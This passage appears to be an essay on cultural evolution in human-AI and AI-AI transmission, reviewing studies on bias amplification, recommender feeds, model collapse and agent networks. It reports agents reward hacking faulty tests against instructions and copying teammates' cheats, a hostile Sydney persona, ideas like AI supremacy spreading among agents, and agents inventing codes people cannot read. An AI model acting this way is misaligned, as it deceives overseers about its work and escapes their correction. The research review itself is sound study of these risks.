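Beheim's long record also helps separate AI's effects from changes that began earlier. Openings became less varied from the mid-1980s, with low points in 1996 and 2012, before AlphaGo existed. Over the same decades, many small communities of Go players gave way to a few large ones. Variety rose moderately when AI arrived. The earlier decline fits Hanson's argument that merging cultures lose variety for reasons unrelated to AI.

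Go players care about more than winning, but Beheim points out that AI advisers optimize only for winning, regardless of whether a game is elegant, exciting or tiring. He compares this with basketball and baseball, where data analysis has improved performance but made the games less entertaining. A professional who finds the new style dull may have to adopt it anyway, because opponents who use it will win. Even if all players preferred a different custom, none of them could change the current one alone. The families trapped in blood feuds face the same problem, with much more at stake.

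### Machines that exaggerate human habits

Language models learn mainly from people, so it isn't surprising that they share some human tastes. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had a language model retell stories in a chain, as psychologists had done with people. According to Youngblood and colleagues' summary, the model favoured negative, threatening and social information, and details that fitted gender stereotypes. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the result is a reason to doubt the suggestion in premise 4 that AI systems always select very differently from people.

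Machines can also amplify a human bias and pass it back to people. In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot (2025), people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the network went from choosing "sad" 50% of the time to 61% over six rounds. When people learned from other people instead, the bias did not grow.

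This is probably because a program trained to predict people's answers is more accurate when it favours the more common one, which turns a slight majority into a larger one. Participants also conformed more when they merely thought they were working with an AI.

These results suggest that people are more likely to adopt and keep what they learn from a machine when it fits their existing habits. In the 2022 route experiment, people soon dropped a useful strategy that required them to accept losses. In the face experiment, they readily adopted an error they were already inclined to make. If this holds more widely, machines will strengthen people's biases more easily than they correct them, unless the benefit of the correction is easy to see. But people can also pick up errors that originate with the machine. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants kept making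 a biased program's mistakes after they had stopped using it.

### Better stories that resemble one another

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In a brainstorming study that Youngblood and colleagues describe, participants had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan. Every idea was different without AI, but with ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Another study found that different people's ideas became more similar with ChatGPT than with a different tool, but each person's own ideas were about as varied, so people could not have noticed the problem from their own lists alone.

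Participants in those studies worked separately, so the results can't show what happens as ideas pass from one person to the next. Shiiku and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which people and AI systems repeatedly chose and rewrote one another's stories. AI-only networks had the most varied stories at first, but mixed networks later had more varied ones. The AI systems kept little of what they received, while people preserved characters and storylines, so mixed networks produced new material that did not immediately disappear.

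Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found almost the opposite division of labour. They split story writing into planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision, and had a different person or AI system do each stage. Across 333 participants and 427 stories, AI tended to preserve and elaborate what was already there, whereas people more often removed or transformed it. Stories written entirely by AI were rated more creative than those written by people, but were more similar to one another.

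The studies may disagree because their tasks differed. Shiiku's participants and AI systems produced new versions of whole stories, while Li's tried to improve a shared draft. Neither study supports a general rule that people preserve culture and machines change it.

Li and colleagues also tried adding one person to an otherwise all-AI chain. A human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the variety lasted through the later AI stages. A person doing the final revision also made the stories more varied, but less creative. Having a person write or review the draft made much less difference. Human influence therefore depends on which stage people work on as well as how much of the work they do, and an index based only on the human share of cultural production would not capture this.

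Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, modelled a population that could learn through social networks, a simple algorithm, or both. Culture accumulated best with both. The algorithm had more influence when people had fewer connections to one another, so people who replaced some of their friends with AI companions would presumably become more open to an algorithm's influence.

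### What people click on and what they say they want

Machines that rank posts, videos and news select culture on a much larger scale than any experiment does. Companies usually design them to increase engagement (clicks, replies and time spent) because it earns money. Brinkmann and colleagues note that engagement is some evidence of what users value, but that what users engage with can differ from what they would prefer.

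*Algorithm mediated social learning in online social networks*, by Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, proposes a reason why what holds people's attention might differ from what they want. People pay special attention to information that is moral or emotional, or that comes from prestigious people or members of their own group. Algorithms designed to hold attention exploit these habits by showing people more of this information. Users may then misjudge what others think, for example by assuming that outrage is more common than it is. Testing this explanation requires measuring what people want separately from what holds their attention.

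In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed. The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

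The study directly measured a gap between what spreads and what people say they want. For political posts on this platform, the algorithm gave more exposure to material that people did not say they wanted. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preference instead, readers saw less anger and hostility but possibly more content that agreed with what they already believed, so the study does not show that this ranking would solve the problem.

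Removing the algorithm doesn't clearly help either. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. The Twitter study measured what people saw and how they reacted to it, while this one measured whether a different feed changed their attitudes, so the findings don't conflict. Together, the studies suggest an algorithm can give people a worse feed without changing their politics much, at least within a few months.

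People can also narrow culture through their choices. Youngblood and colleagues describe an analysis of 130,882 lineages of images on Artbreeder, a website where users remix pictures with AI. Users tended to remix simpler, less original images, even though more original ones led to more popular results. Over time, the images drifted towards a limited range of themes. The AI made some images easier to produce than others, but people decided which ones to build on.

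### Rogers's paradox with a machine teacher

Rogers showed that copying can become common without making a population better off. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) applied his model to AI in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. In their version, people learn from an AI system that is learning from people. They also consider a harmful feedback loop in which relying on AI makes people worse at learning about the world for themselves.

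McElreath and Henrich's example shows why that loop could matter. In it, correct behaviour is worth 10 units, working it out uses up 4, and everyone ends up with 6. If people became so unused to working things out that doing so used up 6 units, copying would spread until only 40% of behaviour was correct, and everyone would average 4. The whole population would be worse off, even though each person would still be copying because it was the best option available.

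The effect also depends on where the machine gets its information. A system that only reproduces what people already do is another copier, and its knowledge becomes outdated when theirs does. A system that explores for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, can supply new information without anyone giving up those 4 units. If the environment changes in one generation out of ten and the machine takes one generation to catch up, people who copy it will be right 90% of the time and average 9 units. Today's language models do some of both, since companies train them on human writing and through trial and error.

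An average of 9 is much better than 6, but hardly anyone would then have a reason to learn independently. Youngblood and colleagues raise a practical version of this concern about young researchers, who are among the heaviest users of AI in science. If they use it to avoid the tasks that build expertise, they may not be able to tell when it is wrong. Premise 2(a) depends on people noticing that a practice is harming them and giving it up. This is harder when the machine that taught them the practice is also their main way of checking it.

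## Culture passed from one machine to another

What a machine teaches people still spreads only if people adopt it. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that harm to people stops limiting what spreads, because a variant can persist in machines when its human carriers fail. This requires machines to pass culture to one another, which happens when developers train new models on text that older models wrote, when agents in a team read one another's work, or when an agent leaves notes for its successor.

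### A model with two kinds of carrier

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Each person who carries a cultural variant passes it on average to 0.8 new people and 0.5 new machines. Each machine that carries it passes it on average to 0.5 people and d other machines. People alone could not keep the variant going, because each would pass it to fewer than one other person on average.

To find out whether the variant spreads, we can count how many new human carriers one human carrier leads to. That person teaches 0.8 people directly. The 0.5 machines they teach each go on to teach d machines, which teach d more each, and so on. As long as d is below 1, every machine that starts such a chain leads to 1 + d + d² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − d), machines in total, counting itself. Each machine in the chain teaches 0.5 people. The number of new human carriers is therefore:

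R = 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose the variant harms people, and the harm reduces transmission from human carriers to both people and machines by a share h. Every route in the formula starts with a human carrier, so R shrinks by the same share. The variant dies out once R × (1 − h) falls below 1, which happens when h exceeds 1 − 1/R.

If d is 0.4, R is 0.8 + 0.25 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.22, and the variant dies out once h exceeds about 18%. If d is 0.8, R is 0.8 + 0.25 ÷ 0.2, or 2.05, and the variant survives until h exceeds about 51%.

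| New machines per machine carrier (d) | New people per human carrier, without harm (R) | Harm at which the variant dies out (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1.22 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 5.8 | 83% |
| Above 1 | Grows without limit | None |

When d is above 1, the variant grows among machines even if its human carriers pass on nothing, so it keeps growing however much it harms people. None of the other numbers can have this effect, because if d is below 1, a variant that stops all its human carriers from passing it on will die out, however well people spread it before. Transmission between machines therefore determines how far decoupling can go, much as survival in the soil determined how deadly a parasite could be without dying out.

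In this model, h measures lost transmission, not lost welfare, so a variant that makes people miserable without making them less likely to pass it on has an h of zero.

Removing the limit on harm does not itself produce harm. Suppose d is 1.2, and compare a harmless variant with one that stops its human carriers from passing on anything. The harmless one eventually grows by about 54% a round and the harmful one by 20%. If each starts with a single machine carrier, the harmless one has about ten times as many carriers after ten rounds, because people also pass it on. This advantage shrinks if people make up only a small part of the audience, but even then the harmful variant has no advantage unless machines pass it on more readily for some other reason. If its d were 1.6 while the harmless variant's stayed at 1.2, it would grow faster. The strong conclusion therefore requires both a d above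 1 and a reason for machines to favour variants that are bad for people.

### Sydney

The best-known pattern that later models picked up is the Sydney persona, named after Microsoft's codename for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020. In November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post but could not confirm that the exchange was real. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing search engine found Sydney moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Microsoft changed Bing within weeks to stop the persona from appearing, but by then people had posted their conversations and newspapers had written about them, and this material ended up in the training data of later models.

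Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models from five companies write 4,536 children's fables. Each model wrote a third of its fables with no instructions about who it was, a third with Bing's original instructions, and a third with only the sentence "You are Sydney". The original Sydney repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of a fault in how Bing chose its words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet doesn't have that fault, but as Sydney it wrote strings of similar sentences, such as "I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake." The effect of a fault in one machine may have become part of a character that other machines can imitate. But Milička and Bednářová offer this as an example and did not measure it, and language models often write in parallel sentences even when they aren't imitating Sydney.

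*What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* mentions reports of Sydney-like threats from Claude 3 Opus and from Copilot, Microsoft's successor to the Bing chatbot. The most striking samples came from the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had not yet trained to behave as an assistant.

This evidence for premise 4 is weak. Sydney is a single case that people remember because it was strange, and nobody has counted the chatbot personas that left no trace. A model's ability to play Sydney on request, like its ability to play Sherlock Holmes, shows only that its training data included text about the character. To count as a carrier, a model would have to behave differently without being asked to. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one without any text about Sydney, and comparing how often each becomes hostile unprompted.

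Sydney also spread through people. Users and journalists shared what they found funny or alarming, and developers collected the results. In the two-carrier model, this is evidence about transmission from machines to people and back, but not about d.

### Models that learn from models

Researchers can study what machines pass to one another by leaving people out of the chain. Training models on their own output tends to make them worse, an effect called model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treated this effect as a case of iterated learning. They used two small models from 2023, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to produce the next generation. Every copy started out the same, so only the text carried anything from one generation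 to the next.

The team measured how systematically the text matched form to meaning. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event, so a systematic language builds them the same way. For LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Text written by people scored about 0.43. Guo and colleagues attribute this pattern to pressure on the language to be easy to learn, with no pressure to be understood. The language first becomes more regular, then loses distinctions that a reader needs.

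Rare forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for plain sentence patterns.

In further runs, the team discarded 30% of each generation's passages before training the next. Discarding passages at random barely helped, and the score still ended at 0.33. When the team instead discarded the passages least useful to a reader, the score ended at 0.48. A larger model judged usefulness by checking whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

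An unfiltered chain of machines could not keep ordinary grammar intact for ten generations, so it would probably not preserve a complicated ideology either. But the filter that kept the language intact involved no people, so machines that choose text for its usefulness to other machines may be able to sustain a culture of their own. Such a filter does not check whether the text is good for anyone. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because the two models were small, the team tested this kind of structure only in English, and developers usually mix new text with older human writing, which earlier research found can prevent collapse.

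Text can also change without any training, when models rewrite it. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase sentences 50 times in a row. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it soon began repeating the same sentences in a loop. Qwen, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama settled on a different pair of sentences. Different models thus end up with different wordings of the same text, as we would expect if each has its own prior. When the models chose words with some randomness, they kept producing new versions for much longer.

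### Cheating that spreads between agents

A habit can spread much faster if agents can see one another's work, because nobody has to train a new model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They were instructed not to use tricks to get past the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

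In one experiment, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Among agents running GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when it contained one. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Only the record differed, so the accepted cheat must have caused the increase. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

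Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings.

Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or about 40% a round, which would put d above 1 while that growth lasted. But contagion explains only part of the cheating. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up about 3% of the ordinary agents in a network, so most of the first 11% must have started for another reason. Honest failure could be one. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

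The habit did not last, either. On the networks' next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In Ramsey and De Block's terms, the cheat was highly transmissible but not very sticky.

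The cheating also did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A habit can therefore spread quickly among copies of one model without spreading to another model.

These experiments come closer than any other evidence on premise 4 to showing machines selecting something that people had forbidden. No agent needed a hostile plan, because the test rewarded the cheat and agents could learn how to do it from the shared record.

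### Ideas that travel between agents

The cheat solved a problem that the agents had, but an idea that does nothing for the agent holding it needs some other way to spread. *Mind Viruses* used a language model to breed ideas for their ability to spread, then tested them on agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages, and afterwards lost all memory except what they had written in their files. If an agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, it has to meet more than 1/p others for the number of agents holding the idea to grow, which is equivalent to d being above 1. In one set of trials, agents that had written the idea into their core instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings with new agents would have been enough.

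The ideas often changed as they spread. A call for AI supremacy turned into a promise to wait until people decided what they wanted. An argument for American dominance became concern about the software the agents ran on. Both kept spreading about as well as before, but this would not have helped anyone who had released them to promote the original message.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. None of the harmful ideologies spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, though some other models adopted them. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. The gap between harmful and harmless ideas is evidence against the view that selection by machines is unrelated to human welfare. But this gap probably exists because companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and it could disappear in models trained differently.

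Such ideas were also much harder to spread in a large group of agents. The same breeding methods failed when agents communicated through posts on a copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. On the real site, the team found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) suggest why in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* More than two million agents had registered on Moltbook by February 2026, but they barely influenced one another. Feedback hardly changed what an agent wrote next, and no agent gained a lasting following. An agent's posts seemed to depend on its underlying model or its first instructions.

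*Form Without Function* (2026) summarises another study, which found that more than 150,000 Moltbook agents had sorted themselves into communities by topic without human help. The two findings are compatible if agents already inclined to write about the same things ended up in the same communities. A researcher who saw only the communities could easily mistake this sorting for one agent influencing another.

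### Languages that people cannot read

Agents that have a reason to cooperate can invent new ways to communicate. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the task of treating a sick, cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms and the other had the list of remedies, so they had to communicate, and every character they sent used up time. When they had plenty of time, they wrote in English. When they had very little time but could talk freely between rounds, they often invented codes. One pair used "@L12gA" to mean "sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left."

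The codes had a kind of grammar, which agents could often use to form and understand combinations they had never seen. The team then replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer, who could see the earlier messages and actions but not the discussions in which the agents had agreed on the rules. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and some asked what a term meant. Results varied widely. With one code, the original pair solved 85% of rounds, and the pair with the newcomer solved 97% under the same conditions. With another, the rate fell from 94% to 55%. Llama 3.3, an older open model that never invented a code, sometimes learned one from others.

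Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the foundations for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation adds to what it inherits. The experiment supports the inheriting part, but it included only one handover, and no generation had to build on an earlier generation's improvements.

Conventions can also form among machines that have learned nothing from human language. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of small neural networks on a game in which one network used a symbol to refer to an object in a scene and another had to pick out the object. Each network learned only from its own games. The networks in each population came to share symbols, and the more widely they shared them, the easier the population's language was to learn. These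 networks are far simpler than a chatbot, since they used only one symbol at a time.

A code for treating an imaginary alien harms nobody, but it weakens premise 2(a) because people cannot refuse or correct something they cannot read. In the two-carrier model, such a code would hardly pass from machines to people, and would spread only if d were high enough. For now, companies can ask agents to write in English, though this slows them somewhat.

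### What still ties machine carriers to people

In the two-carrier model, machines carry on as before however badly people fare. That is unrealistic as long as people run the machines and can respond to harm. Suppose d is 1.2, so that no amount of harm would stop the variant if its machine carriers were independent. If harm instead cut machine transmission by the same share as human transmission, the limit would return, at about 35%. If it cut machine transmission by half that share, the limit would be about 55%, and if by only a tenth, there would be no limit. The limit therefore depends on how strongly harm to people reduces what machines pass on, which differs between developers, customers and the owners of hardware.

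Developers choose what their models learn from. They can remove text about a persona like Sydney before training, and they can train a finished model not to behave that way, as Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually do. Developers take human welfare into account in these choices when they recognise a harm and care about it. Embarrassment is often enough to make them act, and Sydney caused a lot of it. But developers cannot filter out text that nobody has noticed. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* points out that much of the original Sydney text existed only as screenshots, which later models could read but models trained on text alone could not. Technical limits, rather than anyone's decision, kept the earlier models from learning from those screenshots.

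Developers also retire models, which removes every carrier of culture that depends on them. But OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because users wanted it, so in that case demand, rather than human welfare, decided whether the model stayed retired. Developers can't retire open models.

Customers pay for most AI systems, directly or through advertising, so a variant that made a model useless to them would cost its developer money. Customer demand protects people best when they can see the result and suffer from it themselves. A company whose coding agents cheat on tests will eventually end up with broken software, which gives it a reason to complain. Demand protects people less well against slow harms, as with the salty soup, and it does not protect those who are affected by a system but do not pay for it.

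Demand also depends on people having money. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of national income goes to labour. Most people can influence what companies produce because they earn wages. If AI systems did most of the work, and governments did not redistribute the proceeds, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people wanted. Businesses might still pay for AI, as might other AI systems acting for their owners, so companies selling AI would still depend on customers, but fewer people would have enough money to influence them.

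People also own the hardware and can switch it off. Owners want their machines to be profitable, but they have no particular interest in whether the culture those machines pass on is good for strangers. Kulveit and colleagues forecast that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. Even an indifferent owner needs electricity, spare parts and people to maintain the equipment, so for now a cultural variant that destroyed the people who supply them would also destroy the machines that carry it. A culture could leave people lonely, frightened or ill without reaching that limit, as long as enough of them kept supplying and maintaining the machines.
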